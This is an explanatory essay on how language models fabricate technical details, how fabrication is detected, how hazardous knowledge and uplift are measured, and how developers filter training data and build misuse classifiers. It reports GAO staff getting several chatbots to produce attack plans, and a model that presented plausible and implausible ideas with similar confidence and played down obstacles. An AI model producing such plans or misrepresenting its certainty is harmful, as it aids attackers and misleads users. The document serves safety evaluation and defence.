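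The wording of a question also affects whether a model invents detail. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a group of open models accepted non-existent concepts as real 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether they existed, but 33.4 percent of the time when asked what they meant. Asking what a concept means assumes that it exists, just as asking for the weight of an engine's flywheel assumes that there is a weight to report.

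### Twenty details at once

Technical answers usually contain many details. If an answer has 20 details, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. Such an answer contains one error on average.

Real details are rarely independent. If all 20 come from one memorized table, they will tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, 95 percent of answers would be entirely correct and the other 5 percent entirely wrong. At the other extreme, each detail would still be right 95 percent of the time, but every answer would contain exactly one error, in a place that varied from answer to answer.

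A model may also be less accurate in long answers than on single questions. A model that would decline to give the flywheel's weight if asked only for that might well fill in a number to complete a 20-row table. If accuracy fell to 90 percent per detail, only 12 percent of such tables would be entirely right. An early mistake can cause later ones, as when the misprinted bore led to the wrong displacement. Researchers call this snowballing. It makes flawed answers worse but doesn't make perfect answers any rarer, because it starts only after a first error.

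### Error rates in 2026

The best current models recall far more than those of a year ago but still invent a fair amount. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and engineering, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 percent of questions correct. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12 percent wrong. When it fails to give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one about 57 percent of the time. In November 2025 the best models had net scores only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and the test has since become harder.

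Artificial Analysis calls the 57 percent figure a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread because it excludes every question the model got right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8 percent, because a model can keep the rate low by declining questions it can't answer, however little it knows.

Progress is slower on some tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models made up the names of software packages, which are bundles of code that programmers download by name. The rates ranged from 3.63 percent of package names for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in a comparable 2024 test, had a rate of 3.59 percent. None of the five is among today's strongest models, which may do better.

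Figures for systems with search are older and narrower. Naboulsi cites rates of 17 to 33 percent from a 2025 study of commercial legal research tools, which search a case database before answering. Those tools predate current models, and legal questions pose particular difficulties, so the range is a poor guide to how current chatbots with web access perform. Search generally reduces fabrication, but Kalai and colleagues point out that training that rewards guessing still encourages a model to guess when its search finds nothing useful.

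### Why restricted subjects may be worse

Models may fabricate more on restricted subjects, though most of the reasons to expect this are conjecture. The best-supported reason is that sources are sparse. If a secret programme left one public document, many of its figures will appear once in the training data or not at all, and the singleton bound predicts errors in such cases. This prediction applies to models fresh from pretraining, and a finished chatbot might decline to answer instead.

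A secret project can also be famous, and thousands of pages may mention its name while almost none give its specifications. This resembles the misfire Anthropic described, in which a familiar name stops the model from declining to answer. Any claim that this happens more often with restricted subjects would be a guess.

Popular myths probably add to the problem. Models repeat common misconceptions, and secrecy helps myths last because the people who could correct them may not be allowed to. Governments have also published false information to mislead rivals. A model could repeat a planted figure just as it could repeat the old nuclear yields. Nobody knows how many planted figures have ended up in training data.

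Outsiders can't easily settle these questions by testing commercial models, because safeguards block many of the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a test in which the company Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18 percent when a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over the questions it refused, and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. Safeguards would presumably block more questions on restricted subjects than on ordinary science, and the ones that got through might not be typical.

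## Telling accurate recall from fabrication

Suppose a reader doubts that the canal-boat engine's flywheel weighed 212 kg. Only an engineer who has weighed the flywheel can tell her whether the figure is right. She could also search the model's training data for the claim, test whether the model was trained on a particular catalogue, ask the model the same question ten times, ask how sure it is, or have a researcher examine its internal activity. Those methods can show where the text came from or how consistently the model produces it, but not whether the figure is correct.

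### Searching the training data

If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it for text the model produced. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this across trillions of tokens. Its search method, infini-gram, uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. Because the list is sorted, a program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range left to search, which takes about 40 halvings for a trillion tokens.

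*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the steps with a paragraph that a model wrote about the singer Celine Dion. The software splits the paragraph into tokens. Starting from each word, it finds the longest run of tokens that appears verbatim in the training data. It then adjusts the ends so that no word is cut in half, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. One match ends "when she won the 1988", and another begins "Eurovision Song Contest".

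The two halves of that sentence may therefore come from different pages. The sentence about Dion is true, but a false sentence can also consist entirely of matching pieces. For example, "The workshop fitted a flywheel weighing" might appear on one page and "212 kg" on thousands of others.

The tool also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code after changing the names. The tool did well on stretches of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On stretches longer than 15 tokens, it fell about 30 to 45 points behind a competing method on a percentage scale for how high the true source ranks in the results. A fact that the model learned from many differently worded pages may likewise leave no long match.

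A matching page isn't necessarily the page the model learned from, either. Finding the training examples that caused an answer is a harder problem, called fact tracing. In a test described in *TRAK* (2023), researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts, pick out the questions it can answer only after this training, and check whether a tracing method finds the abstracts that state the answers. Even a perfect tracing method would only identify the source, which could itself be wrong. If a model repeated one of the old nuclear yields, a search might lead to an official table with the same incorrect number.

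### Membership inference

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it. Membership inference tries to get around this by guessing whether a model was trained on a given document. As *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) explains, most versions rely on models giving higher probabilities to text they have trained on. In the simplest version, the tester averages the model's loss (the quantity that training reduces) over the document's tokens, and guesses that the document was in the training data if the average is below some threshold.

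Membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, work poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. In most settings the methods barely beat random guessing. One reason is that developers train on an enormous amount of text and go through it only a few times, so a single document has little effect. Another is that texts outside the training data can overlap heavily with texts in it. For example, a news article may be missing from the training data while most of its sentences, copied from a press release, are there.

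Duan and colleagues also explained why some earlier tests had seemed to succeed. The training documents were older than the comparison documents, so a method could do well just by telling old text from new.

Testing many documents together gives better results. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) combined weak evidence from individual paragraphs into a verdict on a document or a whole collection. If a test is right about each paragraph 52 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 1,000 paragraphs will be right about 89 percent of the time. This could help show that a developer trained on a large archive, but it is much less useful for a single memo.

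Stronger methods usually require the tester to train many similar models for comparison. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) did this for models of up to 1 billion parameters, using more than 20 billion tokens of text. An outsider would struggle to do the same for a leading commercial model, whose data and design are secret. The tester also needs a copy of the document, which rules out most classified reports. A positive result would show that the model had trained on the document, but not whether it can recall a given figure from it.

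### Asking the same question repeatedly

A model that lacks a fact may give a different answer each time it is asked. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early method based on this, SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers and flags sentences that the other samples contradict. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues published a more formal version in *Nature*, which they called semantic entropy because it compares the meanings of the answers rather than their wording.

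*HalluScan* (2026) sets out a simple form of the calculation. The tester collects $K$ answers to one question. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "212 kg" and "it weighed 212 kilograms" go together. If group $k$ contains a share $p_k$ of the answers, and there are $M$ groups, the semantic entropy is

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose the reader asks for the flywheel's weight ten times and gets 212 kg five times, 190 kg three times and 240 kg twice. The entropy of these answers is about 1.03, using natural logarithms. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if they all differed. This spread suggests the model is guessing.

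As *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) notes, the method does not need correct answers for comparison. Anyone can therefore apply it to a restricted subject, but it detects only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If the museum catalogue had misprinted the engine's bore as 160 mm, the model might well give 160 mm in all ten answers, and the entropy would be zero.

Consistent errors are common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often all the sampled answers agreed on questions that models had answered falsely. The rate ranged from 39 percent on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99 percent on a set of financial summaries. Token probabilities helped somewhat, because on six of seven datasets they tended to indicate less certainty when a unanimous answer was false. However, for between 21 and 56 percent of the unanimous false answers, they still indicated more certainty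 than the median for answers that were not false.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under at least one rewording of the question from errors that recur under every wording. If any wording brings out the correct answer, the model already had the knowledge. (The paper calls the recurring errors confabulations, while Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors.) A reader who doesn't know the right answer can see that the replies differ but can't tell which to believe.

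### Stated confidence

The reader could also ask the model how sure it is. Testers can use questions with known answers to check whether its stated confidence is calibrated. But a model that is well calibrated on geography may be poorly calibrated on the specifications of a secret programme, and outsiders can't check this because they don't know the correct answers.

Many users probably never ask for a number and judge the answer by its tone, which can be a poor guide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that biology experts found the model presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. Later that year, Anthropic reported a related problem with Claude Mythos 5.1, which gave testers optimistic plans that played down the practical obstacles, then readily revised the plans when challenged. These revisions are hard to interpret, because a model may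 give way just as easily when the user is wrong.

### Probes of internal activity

Researchers who have access to a model's internals can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activity while it answers. The activity is a long list of numbers, $h$. A typical linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

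$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researchers set $w$ and $b$ using answers they have already labelled as right or wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* cites evidence that a model's internal activity can indicate whether an answer is correct even when the text sounds overconfident. It also describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from this activity, which takes less compute than sampling many answers. These probes presumably miss consistent errors, because the semantic entropy they are trained to predict misses them too.

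Outsiders who want to probe a model for restricted content can examine the internals only of open-weight models, and they have no labelled answers to restricted questions. They could train a probe on ordinary subjects, but they couldn't check whether it transferred to restricted ones.

Internal evidence can also show that a model recalled an answer even when the answer is wrong. During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, a faulty answer key rewarded the model for answering 48 to a geometry problem whose solution was 24. In one transcript, the model worked out 24 several times but still answered 48. Anthropic traced the 48 to internal activity already present while the model processed the question, which suggested that it had memorized the wrong answer.

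### Why a good detector can still pass many errors

Suppose a detector combines these methods and correctly classifies 90 percent of accurate answers and 90 percent of false ones. A model gives 1,000 answers about an obscure subject, and 200 of them are accurate. The detector passes 180 of the accurate answers and 80 of the 800 false ones, so about 31 percent of the 260 answers it passes are false.

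In general, if a share $a$ of the answers is accurate and the detector is right with probability $q$, the share of false answers among those it passes is

$$\frac{(1-q)(1-a)}{qa + (1-q)(1-a)}$$

If 80 percent of the answers were accurate, the same detector would pass 720 accurate answers and 20 false ones, so under 3 percent of the answers it passed would be false. A detector that works well on common facts can therefore be much less useful on restricted subjects if models fabricate more there. How much less useful depends on the share of accurate answers on those subjects, which nobody has published.

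This problem is worse in technical answers with many details. If 31 percent of the figures that passed were false, and the errors were independent, a 20-row table of such figures would have about a 6 in 10,000 chance of being entirely correct.

### Checking by experts

Experts can catch errors that automatic methods miss. When testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists in chemical and biological defence work with a version without its usual safeguards. They found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and other figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans.

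Experts also disagree. Two of the chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. A third gave it zero, the score for help that adds nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. They were rating usefulness, which is a looser standard than accuracy, but a developer that hired only one of them could have reached either conclusion.

### Experts who may not answer

The law often forbids people who know the right answer about restricted content from giving it. In the US, *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations bars people with access to classified nuclear information from confirming or expanding on the technical accuracy of such information when it appears in public, even if they only suspect that it is classified. As under the executive order, leaked information stays classified by default, but the Department of Energy will consider declassifying it if the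 disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". An official who confirmed a leaked figure would make the disclosure more authoritative and credible.

The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) explains the policy to the department's staff and contractors. It defines a comment as any activity that would let an unauthorized person find classified information, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. Staff may read an unmarked web page that contains classified information, and they may own or lend a book that does. They may not annotate the page to show that a passage is accurate, or compile a collection of only publications that contain classified information. Penalties for deliberately confirming such information range from administrative to criminal.

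Denials are forbidden too. In training slides on the bulletin, the Department of Energy (2014) gives examples of remarks that staff must not make, including a complaint that the explosive yield in a news article was far too low. Such remarks can help outsiders narrow down the true value. Suppose a company keeps secret how many grams of salt go into a batch of its sauce, and the amount is a whole number between 1 and 1,000. If an employee will say whether a guess is too high or too low, an outsider can find the number in at most ten guesses.

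Declining to comment can also reveal the answer. In the slides' example, an official says there are no nuclear weapons in country X or country Y, then declines to comment on country Z. The bulletin therefore tells staff to use one reply for the whole subject, such as "We do not comment on this type of information."

These rules make it very hard to check a model's answers in public. A model might produce twenty different figures for a secret quantity, one of them correct. The list would be of limited use to anyone who couldn't tell which figure was correct, so an expert who marked it would disclose more than the list did. An independent laboratory could not publish such markings as a test of accuracy. It also could not safely release a detector that worked reliably on classified facts, since anyone could use it to confirm guesses.

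If a chatbot's safeguards made it refuse only when its answer was accurate, each refusal would reveal that it had an accurate answer, much like the official's silence about country Z. A chatbot that declines a whole topic avoids this problem, but it also refuses some harmless questions.

### The nuclear tests of Claude

One way around the problem is to have people who already know the secrets test the models and keep the results to themselves. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models this way. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), it began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings,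 but believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment.

The tests led to a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with Claude into concerning and benign. According to Anthropic, after a year of testing the NNSA gave the company a list of signs that distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and ran it on artificial prompts, so it did not have to hand over users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier over several rounds.

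In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct, which is the source of the "96% accuracy" in news reports. That figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons or whether its answers are true.

The figures are also hard to apply to real use. Together they imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were concerning, a far higher share than is likely in real conversations. With 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been benign. Even with no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If the true rate were 1 percent and one in 1,000 nuclear-related conversations were concerning, then among 100,000 such conversations the classifier would catch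 about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. More than nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

After Anthropic began running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that only concerned news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real conversations but gave no error rates for them.

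Outsiders therefore know how the classifier was developed and how it performed on one artificial test, but not which signs it looks for or what the NNSA's testers obtained from Claude. Anthropic's own knowledge is also limited. According to its system card for Opus 4.6, the company runs no nuclear tests of its own, does not publish the NNSA's results, and receives only "high-level metrics and guidance" from the agency. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, covers four categories of catastrophic risk, none of which is nuclear weapons.

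The future of the arrangement became uncertain in early 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military use. An NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

### Khlaaf's objection

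Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has criticized the arrangement in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article (Gault, 2025). According to the institute's summary, Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

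Anthropic responds that it builds such safeguards before the risks arise. When it announced the classifier, it also argued that developers need to watch whether increasingly capable models can provide dangerous technical knowledge.

Khlaaf's argument is weaker against the classifier than against the tests. Restricted information reaches the public web, and a model might also infer a restricted fact from unrestricted ones, so a developer can't assume that its model contains no restricted information. Even if the model contains none, the classifier may be useful because it can flag a user who is trying to develop a weapon.

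The NNSA's tests of Claude are harder to defend as public evidence. If the NNSA's staff got no real secrets from Claude, the safeguards may have worked, Claude may have had no secrets to reveal, or it may have answered freely and made everything up. The staff could tell a fabricated answer from an accurate one, but they may be unable to say publicly which they saw.

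## Measuring hazardous knowledge and what it adds to risk

The NNSA can check a model's answers against real secrets but can't publish what it finds. A public test made up of hazardous questions and their correct answers would itself spread hazardous knowledge, so most researchers who want to publish use proxy benchmarks. These contain harmless questions, chosen because a model that can answer them tends to have the hazardous knowledge too.

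Suppose the sauce company wants to test whether a chatbot has learned its secret recipe, without printing the recipe in the test. It could ask why emulsions separate, how cooks make a similar sauce that isn't secret, and what mustard does in a dressing. A chatbot that fails all of these questions probably can't produce the recipe, but correct answers may only reflect general cooking knowledge.

### The WMDP benchmark

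In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to biology, computer security and chemistry. Their test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. More than half of the questions concern computer security. Despite its name, the test does not cover nuclear weapons.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They first worked out how an attacker in each field might proceed, then asked about things the attacker would need to know. They mostly chose offensive knowledge because they also wanted the test to guide unlearning, and removing knowledge of safety procedures would make a model less useful to legitimate users.

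At least two experts from different organizations checked the quality of every question. The team dropped any question that an expert considered sensitive, had two more experts screen each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and took legal advice on US export controls.

This screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues then used to test whether the public questions are a good proxy for knowledge that is more hazardous. Two open-weight models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is decent evidence for the proxy, at least in biology. But two models are a small sample, and with only 122 withheld questions, each score on them has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

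Li and colleagues think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine separate facts into a working sequence of steps.

### What a score of 50 percent means

The test software reads the probability the model gives to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most likely letter as the answer. The model therefore never abstains, and random guessing scores 25 percent on average.

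If a model knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random among $m$ options, its expected score $s$ is

$$s = K + \frac{1-K}{m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

With four options, a score of 50 percent gives $K = 0.25/0.75$, or one third. Zephyr-7B, one of the models Li and colleagues tested, scored 65.5 percent in biology and 42.9 percent in computer security. The correction lowers these scores to 54 and 24 percent.

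The correction gives one plausible reading of a score, but it assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, which is rarely true. A model that could always rule out two of the four options, but had to guess between the other two, would also score 50 percent without knowing any answers. A model that has learned a popular myth may choose the mythical answer every time, and so score below chance on those questions.

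### Picking the longest answer

A larger problem is that a model can often pick the right option without knowing the subject. For example, a test might include a question about why a harbour town moved its lighthouse, with the options "cost", "fog", "war" and "because silt had shifted the channel, so that the old light led ships onto a sandbank". Most people would choose the last option even if they had never heard of the town. Test writers tend to add detail to the correct answer to make sure it is correct, and forget to do the same for the wrong ones.

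WMDP has this flaw. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) found that always picking the longest option scores 46 percent on the biology questions. By the formula above, that score would correspond to knowing 28 percent of the answers, even though the method requires no knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues needed a reliable measure for an experiment on filtering training data, so they made two stricter versions. For the "robust" version, they showed three other models the answer options without the questions and discarded every question those models could still answer, which left 868.

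The second version has 1,076 questions and works more like filling in a blank. The model never sees the options side by side. Software gives it the question, measures how probable it finds each answer as a continuation, and selects the most probable one. Long answers would be at a disadvantage if the software simply multiplied the probabilities of their tokens, so it uses perplexity, which averages over the $n$ tokens of an answer:

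$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t\right)$$

The answer with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 at each token has a perplexity of 2. A five-token answer with 0.6 at each token has a perplexity of about 1.67, so it is chosen over the two-token answer even though its total probability is lower (0.08 against 0.25). O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" among the options.

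They trained their unfiltered model until it scored about 50 percent on the public biology test. It scored 43.0 percent on the robust version and 36.3 percent on the fill-in version. After correction for guessing, the share of answers that seem to reflect knowledge is 33 percent on the public test, 24 percent on the robust version and 15 percent on the fill-in version.

The lowest figure may understate what a model knows. The three models could probably answer some of the discarded questions because they knew the subject, which would make the remaining questions harder than the original set. The fill-in version may also miss knowledge that a model would express in other words. Still, more than half of the apparent knowledge disappeared when the format changed, so small differences on the public test are hard to interpret. Researchers continue to report scores on WMDP's multiple-choice questions,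 as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) did in November for two small models.

### Trials on a computer

Even a perfect test of knowledge would describe only the model, while risk depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available sources. To measure uplift, researchers give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare the results. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a trial with a real weapon could break national security laws or international treaties, so these studies use substitute tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria.

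The largest effects have come from work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult questions from eight biology benchmarks and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with or without models.

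Novices with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, and their overall accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4.

Many of the questions required people to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, so an accuracy of 17 percent is better than it sounds. Guesses would rarely be right, because four statements allow 16 possible combinations and ten allow 1,024. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them, while experts without models scored 22.2 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison.

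On the eighth benchmark, the group without models scored slightly higher, 58 percent against 53, but the difference could easily be chance. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start of that task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, which would mean that much of the benefit on the other benchmarks came from finding the right source. The evidence is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

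The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent by itself, while novices using models scored 25 percent. Participants were also overconfident. When novices using models said they were completely sure, they were right about 45 percent of the time.

Ten people are too few to represent novices in general, and participants knew which condition they were in. The main limitation is that the study tested only whether people could get benchmark answers out of a model, so it does not show that they could use those answers in a laboratory.

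### A trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that next step. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours a day in a real laboratory, attempting five harmless tasks that together modeled how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours at the start, in how to use a language model. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

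The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On smaller measures the models seemed to help. Of the people with models, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. They also combined all the tasks in an analysis designed after the fact, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

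This trial does not rule out that models help. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group to finish the central tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results do make a very large effect unlikely for those models and users.

Smaller trials have also produced conflicting results. Bengio and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found little or no effect, and a more recent one in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift of that kind in its trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. They also report that earlier studies often had only 8 to 10 participants.

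The two 2026 papers conflict less than they appear to, because one measured answers and the other measured finished laboratory work. A model can greatly improve answers, but finished laboratory work also depends on many other things. Both papers used models from mid-2025, which are far less capable than today's, so neither gives a current estimate.

### The argument that it is all available anyway

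People who doubt that models add much risk often point out that the hazardous material in training data is already largely public. They argue that if anyone can find it in a library, a model that repeats it reveals nothing new.

In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on covert tests from that spring in which its staff got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to each produce a plan for an attack. GAO concluded that the plans were feasible, based on its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information in the plans wasn't new, but each platform assembled it in less than 12 hours, and GAO says this work would otherwise take weeks or months.

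This supports half of the doubters' argument, since the facts were public. But the argument leaves out how hard it was to reconstruct the secret sauce from them. Somebody had to find the label, the brochure and the interview with the cook, and realize that they belonged together, and a model can do much of that work.

The tests had no comparison group, so the "weeks or months" is a judgement rather than a measurement. GAO also notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Even a feasible plan still has to be carried out. If a project takes two weeks of reading and two years of workshop practice, cutting the reading to 12 hours shortens the project by about 2 percent. The saving matters much more when planning is most of the work, or when people would otherwise give up during the reading.

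Whether knowledge is "available anyway" also depends on whether one counts existing language models as a source. To create a group without AI, Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, which few people do at home. One can estimate what language models add as a whole by comparing AI users with that group. A developer deciding whether to release another model needs to know what that model would add to those already available. The uplift might be close to zero, because users could turn to a competitor's model instead. But if every developer reasons this way, the total effect can be large even though each is right that its own release changed little.

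### Tacit knowledge

Someone could read everything printed about violin making and still make a bad violin. Makers judge the wood partly by flexing and tapping it, and they usually learn how from another maker. Scholars call this know-how tacit knowledge because people who have it can't fully put it into words.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that tacit knowledge matters in the design of nuclear weapons, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made a similar case for biological ones. On this view, a lack of written facts is not the main barrier, so a model that could recite all of them would bring a novice only slightly closer to a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still consider obtaining equipment and materials, and carrying out complex procedures, to be significant obstacles.

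The reply is that models can now plan a project, answer follow-up questions and work out why something failed, as well as recite facts. Bengio and colleagues say that models can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, and that some models can watch video and give advice as the user works. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. If an apprentice mainly needs a teacher to point out mistakes, a model might replace part of the teaching.

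In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Evidently people can learn some tacit knowledge from videos, so the barrier is lower than the argument assumes, but models also do less to lower it.

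Assembling DNA went badly for a different reason. The models often recommended the wrong sequences or materials. People who used them placed their first orders sooner, but ordered the right materials about as often as everyone else. These were errors in explicit information, so more accurate models could fix them, though such models would help less with poor manual skill. The trial also supplied the laboratory and its stock, so it can't show how many novices would have failed to obtain them.

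### When wrong answers help and when they harm

If models fabricate more on restricted subjects, their errors might offer some protection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but misleading answer can deter misuse better than a refusal. A user recognizes a refusal and looks elsewhere, but may spend weeks following bad advice. They offer this as an observation and did not test it experimentally.

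An error in a model's answer gives less protection the sooner the user discovers it. A cook whose sauce curdles knows within a minute and tries again, while a cheesemaker who used the wrong amount of salt may find out after a year, without knowing which of ten steps was at fault. Hong and colleagues point out that errors protect least against experts, who can recognize a bad suggestion. Novices may catch some errors too, since 83 percent of those who used models in the computer trial tried to verify the answers.

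A developer could in principle make a model give false answers on purpose, but those answers would also mislead students, doctors and safety officers who asked for good reasons. An emergency planner given a false figure might prepare for the wrong event.

Wrong answers can also cause accidents. Suppose a hobbyist restoring a steam boiler asks what pressure it can safely hold, and the model gives a figure four times too high. The restoration fails, and the boiler may injure the neighbours. In biology, Zhang and colleagues worry about harm from well-meaning people who are not careful enough, as well as from malicious ones.

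Confident errors may lead more people to try a task. If 100 hobbyists try to restore a boiler and 10 percent succeed, there are 10 working boilers and 90 failures. If a chatbot's encouraging but unreliable advice tripled the number of attempts and halved the success rate, there would be 15 working boilers and 285 failures, some of them dangerous. In the laboratory trial, people with models started tasks more often, but nobody has measured whether models make people more willing to attempt something harmful. WMDP can't help answer that question because it scores every wrong answer as zero, whether acting on it would waste time or cause an accident.

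## Filtering hazardous documents out of training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning hazardous material by filtering its training data, which means removing chosen documents before training. They already discard spam and repeated pages this way. Hazardous documents are harder to pick out because a corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and a dangerous microbiology paper can look much like a harmless one.

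### How a filter works

Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot that doesn't know the sauce company's secret recipe. The developer starts with a word list, because searching for words takes very little computation. The list might include "emulsion", "reduction" and "shallot", and the software sets aside every page that contains at least two of these words. Most pages contain fewer and go straight into the training data. The list will also flag some photography manuals, since photographers talk about emulsions and reductions. It will miss a forum post in which a former cook tells readers to whisk in the yellow stuff until it thickens.

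Next, a classifier scores each page that the word list flagged from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to concern the recipe. The classifier is usually a small language model that the developer has trained on labelled examples. It can keep the photography manual in the training data by giving it a low score, but it can't catch the forum post, because the word list didn't flag it.

The developer then picks a threshold and removes every page that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more pages about the recipe, but also more pages about ordinary cooking. To make up for the lost text, the developer adds other pages or repeats some of the remaining ones. Otherwise, the filtered model might do worse simply because it trained on less text.

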